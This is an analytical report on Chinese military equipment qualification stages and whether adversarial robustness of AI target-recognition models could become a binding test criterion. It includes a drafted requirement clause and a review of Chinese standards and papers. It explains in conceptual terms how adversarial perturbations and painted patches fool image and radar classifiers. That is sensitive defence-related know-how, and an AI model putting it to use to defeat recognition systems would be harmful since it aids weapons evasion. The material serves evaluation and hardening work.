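# Adversarial robustness as a qualification criterion for Chinese intelligent weapons

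## How Chinese weapons are qualified and what adversarial examples are

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to perform within accepted limits while someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. The concept comes from computer science, where researchers found that small, well-chosen changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Armed forces care because an enemy will look for such changes. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses the term intelligent equipment (智能化装备) for weapons and support systems whose functions depend on artificial intelligence. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, a survey from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) wrote that one aim of algorithm testing is to learn which samples make an algorithm stop working.

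Qualification is the official decision, based on test evidence, that equipment meets its requirements. Researchers can find adversarial examples, but rejecting equipment because of them is a qualification decision. China makes these decisions at set points between prototype and service, and a robustness criterion would have to be applied at one or more of those points.

### From performance test to in-service assessment

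The 军队装备试验鉴定规定 govern how Chinese weapons are qualified. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, translates the title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". Xi Jinping signed them as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. They have 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February 2022, according to both 文汇报's *中央军委主席习近平签署命令发布《军队装备试验鉴定规定》* (2022), a Shanghai newspaper's reprint of a Chinese dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, and CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). Grevatt says Xi signed the order on 10 February. The Chinese dispatch says he signed it "recently" and gives 10 February as the date the regulations took effect, which is probably the better reading.

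The dispatch describes the content of the regulations only briefly. They set out a sequence of five steps over the life of equipment: performance test, status qualification, operational test, fielding finalisation and in-service assessment. They also adapt test methods to the trend towards networked and intelligent equipment, though the dispatch gives no example of how. Neither news item mentions manipulated inputs or any pass mark.

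A military standard of the following year explains the five steps. 中央军委装备发展部's *Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (2023) is a glossary from the CMC's Equipment Development Department for the officers who supervise procurement contracts. Its definitions come down to this:

| Step | What it settles | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test (性能试验) | Whether equipment meets the tactical and technical figures in its project approval and development requirements, and where its performance limits lie | The contractor runs verification tests during development; an official test and evaluation institution organises the qualification tests |
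| Status qualification (状态鉴定) | Decision on whether the equipment conforms to its requirements for performance and use; includes a review of its digital model | No body named |
| Operational test (作战试验) | How effective and suitable the equipment is in near-combat surroundings and against opposition | No body named |
| Fielding finalisation (列装定型) | Decision on how far the equipment satisfies its mission, with checks on secure supply, steady quality and capacity for batch production | No body named |
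| In-service assessment (在役考核) | How well equipment already with units meets their needs for combat use and support | No body named |

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone whose software detects vehicles in video illustrates how the stages differ. Its development requirements might specify that it find 90 per cent of vehicles at three kilometres in daylight, and the performance test would check this. If the drone passed status qualification, the factory would build a small batch to prove the production line and supply the operational test. In that test, a unit would fly the drones against an opposing force that hides, moves and jams. After fielding finalisation, the drone would go into service, where evaluators would assess whether ordinary units can use it in combat and keep it running. This in-service assessment is the last stage, and the glossary attaches no further formal decision to it.

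Public sources only partly show who decides. The glossary separates the contractor's own tests from the official ones, so a manufacturer's laboratory result is not enough by itself for status qualification. For fielding finalisation, it refers only to "prescribed authority and procedures" (规定的权限和程序). Status qualification and fielding finalisation are both based on the project approval, the overall development requirements (研制总要求), the relevant standards and a test master plan (试验总案), which sets the indicators, test arrangements and resources. A robustness criterion would have to appear in one of those documents to be binding.

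Qualification also differs from acceptance, which checks the items a factory delivers. Under 中央军委装备发展部's *装备检验验收要求* (2023), military representatives inspect the equipment the PLA orders or sends for repair. The distinction matters for software because every copy of a trained model can match the approved version exactly and share its weaknesses.

Of the test stages, the operational test is closest to adversarial robustness, because its definition already includes opposition. Electronic warfare offers a precedent. In *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, Wang (2019), writing from PLA Unit 91776, argued that testers can judge electronic warfare equipment properly only in a realistic battlefield environment, since its whole purpose is to contend with an opponent. His model was largely American, with test agencies independent of developers, buyers and users, and trials that also draw on training and exercises.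 He urged China to clarify responsibilities between its own testing bodies and to simulate the enemy's equipment and tactics. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, a Chinese article on American practice, describes operational testing of space equipment as a newly required and extremely difficult step.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. A small hypothetical image classifier illustrates how this works.

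Suppose the classifier receives grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and has to tell tanks from trucks. It multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel by a weight $w_i$ that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i + b$$

The constant $b$ is also learned. The output is "tank" if $s$ is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a tank scores $s = 150$, so the output is correct.

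An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by two brightness levels and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by two. (This assumes that no pixel is too close to black or white to change that much.) Each of the 10,000 changes lowers the score by only 0.02, but together they lower it by 200, to −50, and the classifier labels the image "truck". Each pixel has changed by less than one per cent of the brightness scale, and a person would still see the same tank.

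Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel is equally likely to go up or down by two levels, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$, a hundredth of the shift the attack produces. The gap widens with the size of the picture, because the attack's aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of pixels, while random changes add up only in proportion to its square root. For random changes to typically shift the score by 150, each would have to be about 150 levels, more than half the brightness scale, which would badly degrade the picture.

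Real image classifiers are deep neural networks, which stack many such weighted sums with non-linear steps in between, so an attacker cannot read the right pixel changes from a single set of weights. He can still calculate how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, take a small step in the harmful direction, and repeat. This calculation requires access to the model's internals, but attackers without that access can send the model queries and learn from its outputs.

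Weather, like noise, differs from such an attack because its effects are not aimed at the pixels that matter most to a particular network. This is true even of fog, which can degrade a picture far more than a change of two brightness levels. A tester can therefore collect pictures across a stated range of visibility and report a meaningful average.

Jamming is easier to confuse with an adversarial example because it is also deliberate. It usually overwhelms a receiver with energy or cuts a link, and the loss is often noticeable. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that Chinese writers worry about this kind of jamming for drones that depend on ground stations. An adversarial example leaves the sensor and the link working, so the picture arrives intact, but the model returns a wrong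 answer that may look as confident as a right one.

Decoys and camouflage resemble adversarial examples, but a good inflatable tank deceives human observers as well as machines. An adversarial pattern only has to deceive the model and may look to a soldier like dirt or odd paint. Bresnick's sources also mention an enemy contaminating the training data, which affects the model while it is learning, whereas an adversarial example targets a trained model.

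Chinese test engineers already distinguish random from deliberate damage in a related problem. Liang and colleagues simulated two communication networks of 100 drones each and removed drones one by one, first at random and then by choosing the most influential. Both networks broke up gradually under random losses and much faster when the most influential drones were removed. The experiment concerned the links between drones rather than what a model recognises, but testers can draw the same lesson for models, that results for random damage are a poor guide to the effects of deliberate damage.

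### Why a fixed specification fits learned software poorly

Conventional weapons testing reasonably assumes that a limited number of tests can predict how physical equipment will perform. If a shell fires correctly at the coldest and hottest temperatures in its specification, it will very probably fire at those in between. If a random sample from a batch passes, the rest will probably pass too, because they were made on the same line from the same drawings. The 2023 glossary from 中央军委装备发展部 reflects both kinds of inference in its descriptions of performance tests, which check fixed figures and explore the limits of performance, and sampling inspection, which infers the quality of a batch from a few items.

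Learned software weakens the first assumption. The invented classifier has no clear limits like the ends of a temperature range. It fails on images that differ by only two brightness levels from ones it classifies correctly, so a tester who measures performance at the extremes of light and range can miss every failure.

The sampling argument also does not cover deliberate attacks. Suppose testers show the classifier 1,000 new pictures and it gets every one right. They can then be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for pictures drawn from the same source in the same way. An attacker starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and searches for the nearest one that it gets wrong. If all 1,000 pictures scored less than 200 away from zero, he could turn every one of them into an error with the two-level change, even though the classifier had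 passed the test perfectly. Testing more pictures of the same kind could lower the 0.3 per cent bound, but it would not show how the classifier performs under attack.

Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different argument, which they adopted from the American military. An AI algorithm has a vast space of possible inputs and its reasoning is a black box, so testers can neither trace every path from input to output nor reliably predict what the system will do. In 2020 they judged that China had almost no research on general test standards for swarms.

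Their remedy has at least four parts: indicators for a specific combat setting, data from real and simulated scenes, simulation under extreme conditions, and finally operational trials. They also wanted testers to consider how well an algorithm resists interference and how to stop an enemy from penetrating or exploiting it. But their proposed formula for grading a swarm's search algorithm combines only the drones' distance from their targets, the time they take, the conditions of the search, and how the length of their routes compares with the best possible. It has no term for an opponent who tampers with what the drones perceive.

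A model can also change after the test. Developers retrain models when new data come in, and the new version may produce different results on pictures that the old one handled well. Opponents can also study equipment over years of service and change their attacks. A specification that fixes one model and one set of attacks on the day of qualification therefore becomes outdated in a way that a specification for a gun barrel does not. Any criterion has to specify which software version it covers and what happens when the version changes.

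### What Chinese experts say about the problem

The most systematic outside account of these worries is Bresnick's study, which CSET published in June 2024. He searched a 30 March 2023 snapshot of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's main database of academic journals, for articles from January 2020 to December 2022 that matched paired keywords, such as "weapon" with "artificial intelligence" or "deterrence" with "machine learning". He read the titles and abstracts of all the results, then read in full the 130 articles that were relevant to military AI. His analysis concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles.

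PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The remaining 11 came from writers with other or unknown affiliations. More than three-quarters appeared in journals under the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. These writers were addressing colleagues, which gives their complaints some weight.

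The Chinese authors question the trustworthiness of current systems, which they describe as hard to explain, hard to predict and fragile when conditions shift. Some fear that unreliable systems could hit friendly forces or civilians, or help to start a war. The papers mention adversarial examples, which they more often call adversarial samples, as a weakness of neural networks that have learned from too little data or from one particular dataset. Bresnick's table of concerns about trustworthiness has 20 entries. Eight deal with explainability and two with robustness and security, and only one of the 20 mentions adversarial samples.

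Several authors say the standardisation of intelligent weapons is at an early stage and ask for common standards for algorithms, data and test methods. They regard testing as essential for trust but see no way to test an autonomous weapon in every scenario it might meet. Tests are also expensive and can be dangerous. Some authors want standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, some want special facilities for testing unmanned equipment, and others want each component tested separately before the components are linked. A recurring concern is the lack of realistic data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some authors find that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. This makes it harder both to train a model and to choose the images for testing it.

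Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese experts. He also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings. This is reasonable, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, but an author may call for test standards without implying that the PLA falls short. The most important limitation here is the choice of keywords, which concern weapons, deterrence and strategic stability. None concerns testing, robustness or image recognition, so the search would have found technical papers on adversarial examples only by chance. The small share of such examples in his results probably reflects the search more than Chinese research. Bresnick also warns that the authors may not know of secret work and that censorship may have removed some views.

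Many of the complaints also probably predate the test and evaluation regulations, which took effect in February 2022, when the period he covers had less than a year left. The Equipment Development Department's 2023 glossary has since given contract supervisors shared definitions for each test stage. It has more than 170 terms, including several for software, but none for a trained model, training data, robustness or adversarial inputs. A contract glossary is an unlikely place for such terms, but their absence means that a supervisor could not take definitions from it.

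Later journal articles suggest that some practical problems with data continued. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), written mainly from PLA Unit 95910, deals with a type of equipment that had produced masses of test data. Others had been unable to use the data because the rules on what to share and with whom were unclear, coding was inconsistent and interface rules were missing. The team wrote standards and built a platform to fix this. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) proposed moving part of the operational test into digital models of equipment and terrain, which they found quicker and cheaper than trials with real equipment. Their abstract describes checks on whether the models are credible but mentions no attack on the equipment's perception. Both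 articles fit Bresnick's view that the test system is still being built, but neither can confirm or refute what the authors he studied believed about adversarial samples.

### What outsiders can see

Neither Zhong's nor Ye's team names the equipment it worked on. The Chinese texts use the stock phrases 某装备 and 某型装备, "a certain equipment" and "a certain type of equipment". This is typical of the sources available to readers abroad. Open journals and university theses describe methods, frameworks and complaints in some detail, but they tend to omit the weapon's name, its required figures and its actual results.

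The 1984 *军用标准化管理办法*, a joint measure of China's cabinet (国务院) and the CMC (中央军委), defines a military standard as a technical standard that serves military needs and gives defence research, production, use and maintenance a common technical basis. Some of these standards can be read online, such as two from 2023 on contract terms and acceptance, but many cannot.

Group standards (团体标准), which associations issue for voluntary use, are much easier to find. Liang and colleagues pointed to one from 2018 on assessing deep-learning algorithms, which an open-source software alliance had drafted with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and other institutions. More followed in 2025. A military university's participation shows military interest in such a standard but does not make it binding on weapons.

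The development requirements, test master plans and test reports for particular weapons would settle whether China already applies a robustness criterion, but most of these documents are not public. Even the 2022 regulations are known publicly only through news summaries of a few paragraphs. Revised rules on military equipment research, in force since 1 March 2025, cover confidentiality as well as quality control and acceptance procedures, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

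A classified requirement could set a pass mark for adversarial robustness that no journal mentions. A journal can also publish a proposal for a pass mark that no procurement office has read.

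## Writing adversarial robustness into a requirement

No module can fail a requirement to "have good adversarial robustness", because the requirement doesn't specify what to test or which results count as failure. A testable clause must specify the function under test, the equipment's operating conditions, the attacker, how much performance the function may lose under attack, what evidence counts and the consequence of failure. If it leaves any of these open, the contractor and the tester can each interpret it in their own favor.

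The most damaging omission from a robustness requirement is the attacker. The invented classifier from the previous section mistook a tank for a truck after an attack of two brightness levels per pixel. An attack of one level only lowers the tank's score from 150 to 50, so the output stays "tank". The classifier passes the one-level test and fails the two-level test solely because the attack budget differs. The attack budget is the set of limits a test places on the attacker: the size of the change, knowledge of the model, the number of queries and the physical means.

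A limit on the permitted loss can also be ambiguous. If a clause allows a loss of "ten per cent" from a detection rate of 90 per cent, some readers will take the minimum to be 80 per cent (ten percentage points lower) and others 81 per cent (a tenth lower). Limiting only the loss also favours weak modules. Under a ten-point limit, a module that finds 60 per cent of vehicles normally and 55 per cent under attack passes, while one that drops from 95 to 80 per cent fails, though it finds far more vehicles in both cases. Setting a minimum detection rate under attack avoids both problems.

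### An illustrative clause for a vehicle-recognition module

The clause below is an illustration written for this report, not taken from any Chinese document. It applies to the hypothetical reconnaissance drone from the previous section, and its figures are placeholders.

> 1. The vehicle-recognition module, running in the contractor's delivered software build on the drone's own processor, shall find at least 90 per cent of vehicles of the listed types at ranges up to three kilometres, in daylight and with visibility of at least five kilometres. It shall raise no more than one false alarm per ten minutes of video.
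> 2. Under the same conditions and false-alarm limit, the module shall find at least 80 per cent of these vehicles when an opponent with a copy of the model has covered up to one-fifth of each vehicle's visible surface with a printed or painted pattern.
> 3. The official test institution shall design the patterns and withhold them from the contractor until the test. The module shall reach 80 per cent against each type of pattern in the test master plan, and the institution shall report how many vehicles it showed and how many the module found.
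> 4. A module that misses any of these limits shall not proceed to status qualification. Once the contractor has corrected it, the institution shall repeat the whole test with new patterns.
> 5. Any change to the model, its compression or the camera invalidates the result.

Without the limit on false alarms, the contractor could lower the confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle until the module marked almost everything in view. The module would then score well under any attack but be useless to the unit flying the drone.

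The first paragraph names the delivered build because developers often shrink a network to fit a small processor, for example by pruning weights that contribute little to the output. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training* that conventionally pruned networks lack adversarial robustness. A good result for the full-size model on a laboratory server may therefore not hold for the pruned version used in flight.

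The attacker in the second paragraph paints vehicles because an enemy on the ground can do that much more easily than edit pixels inside the drone. The limit of one-fifth of the surface is probably lenient, because it could exclude attacks like the one in *针对图像分类的鲁棒物理域对抗伪装* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024). That paper, partly from two army academies, describes a single camouflage pattern that was designed to work from every viewing angle and deceived image classifiers.

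The last paragraph also applies to updates after equipment enters service. *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian developers used battlefield data to raise the Lancet-3 attack drone's accuracy in recognising armoured vehicles from 65 to 89 per cent. Even if those figures are right, they do not show whether the updated model is harder to deceive.

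### The 2025 group standard on reliability

A drafter looking for public Chinese wording could start from *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (T/CICC 35012-2025). The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, published it on 12 September 2025, and it took effect the same day. It is a voluntary group standard, so a weapons developer has to follow it only if a contract or another binding document cites it.

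The scope covers requirements, assessment and verification for the reliability of complex intelligent systems that operate in open and uncertain environments. CICC defines such a system as one that combines perception, cognition, decision and execution and uses machine learning or similar methods. Both the hypothetical drone and a driverless taxi would qualify. The text does not mention weapons, and some of its measures are commercial, such as the cost of downtime in yuan.

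The list of drafters has a much stronger connection with defence. It has 17 entries, and at least six come from the state defence industry:

- two institutes of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, one for systems engineering and one for technical and economic research
- the software engineering and evaluation centre of the ordnance industry (中国兵器工业软件工程与评测中心)
- the 10th Research Institute of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation
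- two aviation institutes, 中国航空综合技术研究院 and 中国航空系统工程研究所

Beihang University, a Beijing aerospace university with long-standing defence work, heads the list of organisations that helped write the standard, and two of its institutes are listed separately. The others include China Agricultural University, an airline maintenance company and the University of Warwick. No PLA unit, military academy or procurement office is listed. The defence industry therefore had a part in writing the standard, but this does not show that the PLA has adopted it.

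Two related standards have closer ties to weapons than the reliability standard, which lists only national and international standards as normative references. CICC's *Technical requirements for environmental adaptability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) includes two military standards on environmental requirements for weapons and equipment in its normative references. CICC's *Technical requirements for maintainability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) cites the reliability standard and military standards on maintainability and logistic support.

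#### Three definitions

CICC defines the reliability of an intelligent system as its ability to keep its functions and performance within an acceptable range, in a specified environment and for a specified period, despite drifting data, adversarial interference (对抗干扰) or failed components. Robustness is the ability to maintain function or performance under disturbance, noise or a shift in the data. Adversarial robustness is the ability to maintain performance and safety thresholds under adversarial perturbations, including perturbations that are limited in size or physically achievable.

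The first two definitions are adapted from GB/T 41867-2022, the national vocabulary for artificial intelligence, but no source is cited for the third. The three overlap, since reliability already includes resistance to attack and the definition of robustness does not distinguish accidental from deliberate disturbance. A contractor who promises "robustness" could therefore offer tests with noise and bad weather as proof. A contract meant to cover attacks should use the term "adversarial robustness" and specify the limits that the definition leaves open, such as the safety threshold.

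#### Shall, should and may

CICC drafted the text under GB/T 1.1-2020, the national rules for writing standards. In these rules, 应 ("shall") marks a requirement, 宜 ("should") a recommendation and 可 ("may") a permission. Even a requirement binds only those who have agreed to follow the standard.

Most of the mandatory requirements on data and models are in the clause on qualitative requirements. It requires developers to include noisy and abnormal samples in the training data, cover extreme conditions and combined interference in the test data, and run stress tests with noise, missing data and abnormal samples. It recommends, but does not require, setting a minimum share of extreme and abnormal samples in the training data. The clause does not mention adversarial samples. The term "abnormal sample" (异常样本) could cover them, but a contractor who tests only with corrupted video frames can make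 a good case that it has complied.

The standard introduces its attack-based tests, which range from calculated pixel changes to printed patches, with 可采用 ("may use"). It comes closest to an acceptance criterion in its guidance on adversarial training, which means mixing attacked examples into the training data. That guidance also uses "may" when it lists the average result over several attacks as the final acceptance measure (最终验收口径), and it gives no figure for that measure.

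Two life-cycle provisions cover adversarial attacks, but neither sets an attack budget or a pass mark, so a contractor could satisfy both while testing against only a very weak attack. The first requires developers to ensure during validation that the system meets its reliability requirements, and the definition of reliability covers adversarial interference. The second requires operators to monitor the system in service, which includes detecting adversarial inputs.

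A comparison with the illustrative clause shows what a drafter would have to add:

| Element | Illustrative clause | CICC's reliability standard |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Find vehicles of listed types | Developers shall define the task and its limits |
| Conditions | Daylight, up to three kilometres, visibility of at least five | Test data shall cover extreme and boundary conditions |
| Attacker | Has a copy of the model and paints up to one-fifth of the surface | Testers may specify the attacker's knowledge and the attack budget |
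| Permitted loss | At least 80 per cent found, for each type of pattern | No figure |
| Evidence | Official tests with patterns the contractor has not seen | Testers may report accuracy under attack; no rule on who tests |
| Consequence | No status qualification before a full retest | None for failing an attack test |

Anyone who cites the standard in a contract should also check its details. It wrongly describes validation loss as the average loss on the training set, when validation loss measures error on data kept out of training. The environmental adaptability standard lists this standard under the wrong title.

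### Proposals in the journals

A short search of the open literature found no Chinese article that proposes adversarial robustness as a condition for accepting or qualifying a particular kind of equipment. A fuller search of the defence journals, such as 指挥与控制学报, 兵工学报 and 火力与指挥控制, might find one. The closest articles either evaluate models without linking the result to an official decision, or describe ways of trying to make them more robust.

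In *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to assess air combat systems that classify targets with a neural network. Harbin Institute of Technology lists the paper among its publications. The researchers argued that such systems lack a sound method for evaluating reliability, and based their own on data, algorithm and platform. Robustness is thus part of a broader judgement about reliability, much as in the CICC standard.

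The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha has treated the subject more directly. *深度卷积神经网络图像识别模型对抗鲁棒性技术综述* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey from NUDT and a Beijing remote-sensing institute, defined adversarial robustness for models that recognise objects in optical and radar images and reviewed ways to evaluate it. It listed the military among the fields where a lack of such robustness is a serious hazard. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022), from NUDT's College of Systems Engineering, dealt entirely with evaluation. Both papers cover classes of model, whereas a qualification criterion would need to specify a particular piece of equipment and a limit.

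*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, by Shen, Chen and Zhong, covers a more specific type of equipment. Two of them are at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute and the third is at a national laboratory for automatic target recognition. Their model identifies targets from high-resolution range profiles, which show how strongly each part of a target reflects radar along the line of sight. They attacked it with and without access to its internals, found it insufficiently robust and proposed a lightweight way to strengthen it. A tester would want this kind of evidence, but the paper gives no rule for when to accept the model.

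Chen (2022), of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, argued in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* that adversarial examples put every system that uses deep learning at risk and can delay or break an opponent's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This argument gives military buyers a reason to require adversarial robustness, but it does not define the requirement.

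These articles show that Chinese researchers, several of them at a military university, know the weakness well and can measure it. Public sources do not show that anyone has used such measurements to set a limit with consequences for systems that fail to meet it.

### A separate criterion or part of an existing one

The case for treating adversarial robustness as part of reliability is mainly practical. Engineers already write reliability figures into requirements, and CICC's definition of reliability covers attacks. CICC also put its detailed tests for adversarial robustness in its reliability standard, although it has separate standards for several other qualities, including *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025) and *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025).

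The difficulty is that reliability figures usually average over many uses. Suppose a module succeeds on a share $r_0$ of ordinary inputs and a share $r_a$ of attacked ones, and that attacks make up a share $p$ of all inputs. Its overall success rate is

$$R = (1-p)\,r_0 + p\,r_a$$

With $r_0 = 0.95$ and $r_a = 0.20$, the module fails on most attacked inputs. If testers assume that one input in a hundred is attacked, $R$ is still about 0.94. If they assume half, it falls to 0.575. A requirement of 0.90 would let the module pass with any assumed $p$ below $0.05/0.75$, or about one input in fifteen. Engineers can estimate the frequency of wear and weather effects from experience, but the opponent chooses $p$ and will attack more often once he finds that it works. A separate minimum for $r_a$ removes the need to estimate $p$.

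GJB 5000B is a Chinese military standard that grades how well an organisation develops software. Chen and colleagues write that thousands of defence companies are certified under it, and credit it with a 20 per cent fall in defects without explaining how the fall was measured. Its methods help with version control, which any robustness clause needs, but it certifies a developer's process and does not test a model. Chen and colleagues trace most software failures to logical errors made during development, and expect reliability to rise as programmers correct them. An adversarial example can succeed when every line of code works as intended, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Chen and colleagues mention robustness only in relation to noisy data in algorithms that predict faults.

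Resistance to interference fits better in one respect, since it assumes an enemy. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also from NUDT, reviews attacks on radar recognition and defences against them as a contest between two sides. Wang's argument that electronic warfare equipment needs a realistic opponent applies here too. However, testers might use the wrong measurements, because 干扰, the word for interference in CICC's definition of reliability, is also the ordinary Chinese word for jamming. They could read the requirement as a jamming test, which a radar could pass and still be easy to deceive.

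The requirement could also be placed under information security. Sun and colleagues began their survey from that angle, and the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025) has "information security" in its full title. Security specialists are used to stating what an attacker knows and can do, which reliability engineers seldom have to do. However, much security work concerns access to systems and data, and an enemy trying to fool a drone by painting a truck needs no access to the drone.

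The stronger case is for giving adversarial robustness a separate figure, whatever heading it comes under. A drafter could put it in the reliability part of the development requirements, where engineers will look for it, as long as no average can hide a failure under attack. *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of civilian engineering, describes a "robustness gap" between fragile neural networks and the extreme robustness that engineering systems need. If the gap is as wide as the review argues, many modules would fail a strict limit at first, and buyers would have to accept delay, relax the limit or restrict how military units use the equipment.

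A separate figure also gives contractors a specific target when they train a module. They may improve its results on the attacks they expect without making it much harder to deceive in other ways, so the figure's usefulness depends on the attacks used in testing.

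## Choosing the attacks and their limits

The hypothetical classifier in the previous section passed one test and failed another only because the second allowed a larger change. A tester must also specify the rest of the attack budget, starting with the attacker's goal. Published experiments often omit some of these details, which makes their results hard to compare or to use in a requirement.

### The attacker's goal

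Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) described attackers by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, the NUDT survey that the previous section cited by its Chinese title. Gao and colleagues used similar categories for radar in 2023. Both reviews predate the 2025 group standard and much recent work on radar, but the standard still relies on several of their categories.

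An enemy who wants to protect his tanks only needs the drone to label them as something else, which researchers call an untargeted attack. An enemy who wants the drone's operators to strike a bus needs the model to label the bus as a tank, which takes a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A module can therefore look robust in a targeted test and do much worse in an untargeted one. Sun and colleagues recommended using both.

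A module that searches video for vehicles can also miss a vehicle altogether. Gao and colleagues list hiding the target among the aims of attacks on detection networks, along with changing its label and disrupting the boxes the network draws around possible targets. The illustrative clause in the previous section requires the module to "find" vehicles, so it covers hiding. It doesn't specify whether a tank reported as a truck counts as found, which a real requirement would have to do.

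The budget in this section leaves out backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data or process so that a chosen pattern later triggers a chosen error. In 2023 Gao and colleagues knew of no published backdoor research on radar recognition. A buyer worried about backdoors needs separate checks on where the contractor's data and pre-trained models came from.

### Knowledge and queries

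Gao and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. A grey-box attacker knows the type and structure of the network but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows only the outputs the model returns for the inputs they submit. CICC's reliability standard names all three levels without defining them, so a contract that cites it should define them.

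Most of the radar research that Gao and colleagues reviewed assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model's internal details. They pointed out that a real opponent would struggle to get that information, because a radar operator and the target he is observing know little about each other and don't exchange data. The opponent also can't see the model's output for his last attempt. He is therefore weaker than a black-box attacker as they define it, who can query the model.

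There are still good reasons to include a white-box test in qualification. If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy could recover its model. Also, a module that withstands the strongest white-box attack within a given size limit will withstand any less informed attacker within the same limit. A good black-box result gives no such assurance about an attacker who later obtains the weights. However, testers can rarely prove that they used the strongest white-box attack.

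The number of queries needs its own limit, because black-box attackers differ widely in how many they can make. An attacker who can't query the model has to develop his attack on another one and hope it carries over, while an attacker with thousands of queries can search for a weakness by trial and error. An enemy who paints a truck and waits to see whether the drone notices it can make only a handful of queries, and may lose a truck each time. An enemy who has captured a drone but can't extract its weights can query it as often as he likes. A limit of 10,000 queries is therefore reasonable for representing an enemy with a captured drone, but too high for one who is testing painted trucks.

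Queries are also different from computing steps. Some attacks calculate a change to the input in one step, and others refine it over many. A white-box attacker can run these steps on his own copy of the model without querying the drone. Sun and colleagues noted that multi-step attacks tend to work better, but thought single-step attacks also deserve close attention in military applications.

### How large a change

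Researchers usually measure the size of a change with a norm, a formula that turns all the changes in a picture into one number. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and the picture has $n$ pixels, the two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only slightly. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows many small changes or a few large ones. Sun and colleagues listed 32 typical attacks in their survey, and all but one measured the change with a norm of this family. Most used L-infinity, L2 or both.

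Research on colour pictures commonly uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by up to eight levels, about 3.1 per cent of the range. People can barely see such a change in most pictures, but it could lower the invented classifier's score by up to 800, more than five times the drop required to make it mislabel the tank.

A patch, by contrast, changes a small area as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Suppose the attacker can replace a mid-grey square of 11 by 11 pixels in the tank picture. He makes each pixel black or white, whichever lowers the score. Each pixel lowers it by about 1.275, and the 121 pixels together lower it by about 154. The table compares this patch with the two-level attack from the first section.

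| | Every pixel by two levels | Patch of 11 by 11 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture changed | 100% | 1.2% |
| Largest change to a pixel (L-infinity) | 2 levels, or 0.8% of the range | 128 levels, or 50% of the range |
| L2 norm | 200 | About 1,400 |
| Score after the attack | −50 | About −4 |

Both attacks make the system classify the tank as a truck. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel allows the attack that alters every pixel but rules out the patch, which is more practical for an enemy on the ground. A limit of two per cent of the picture's area does the reverse. A tester who cares about both attacks needs two separate limits, because no single norm describes both sensibly.

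Sun and colleagues tested an extreme case of a small change, altering a single pixel in each picture. They trained one network on optical satellite pictures and another on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) pictures, which a moving radar builds up from its echoes. The pictures showed five kinds of land or water and measured 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel was about a thousandth of the picture. Changing the pixel at the same position in the optical and radar pictures cut the optical network's accuracy from 92.36 to 30.98 per cent and the radar network's from 81.24 to 42.07 per cent. The networks that recognise targets for weapons usually work on larger pictures, where a single pixel should matter less.

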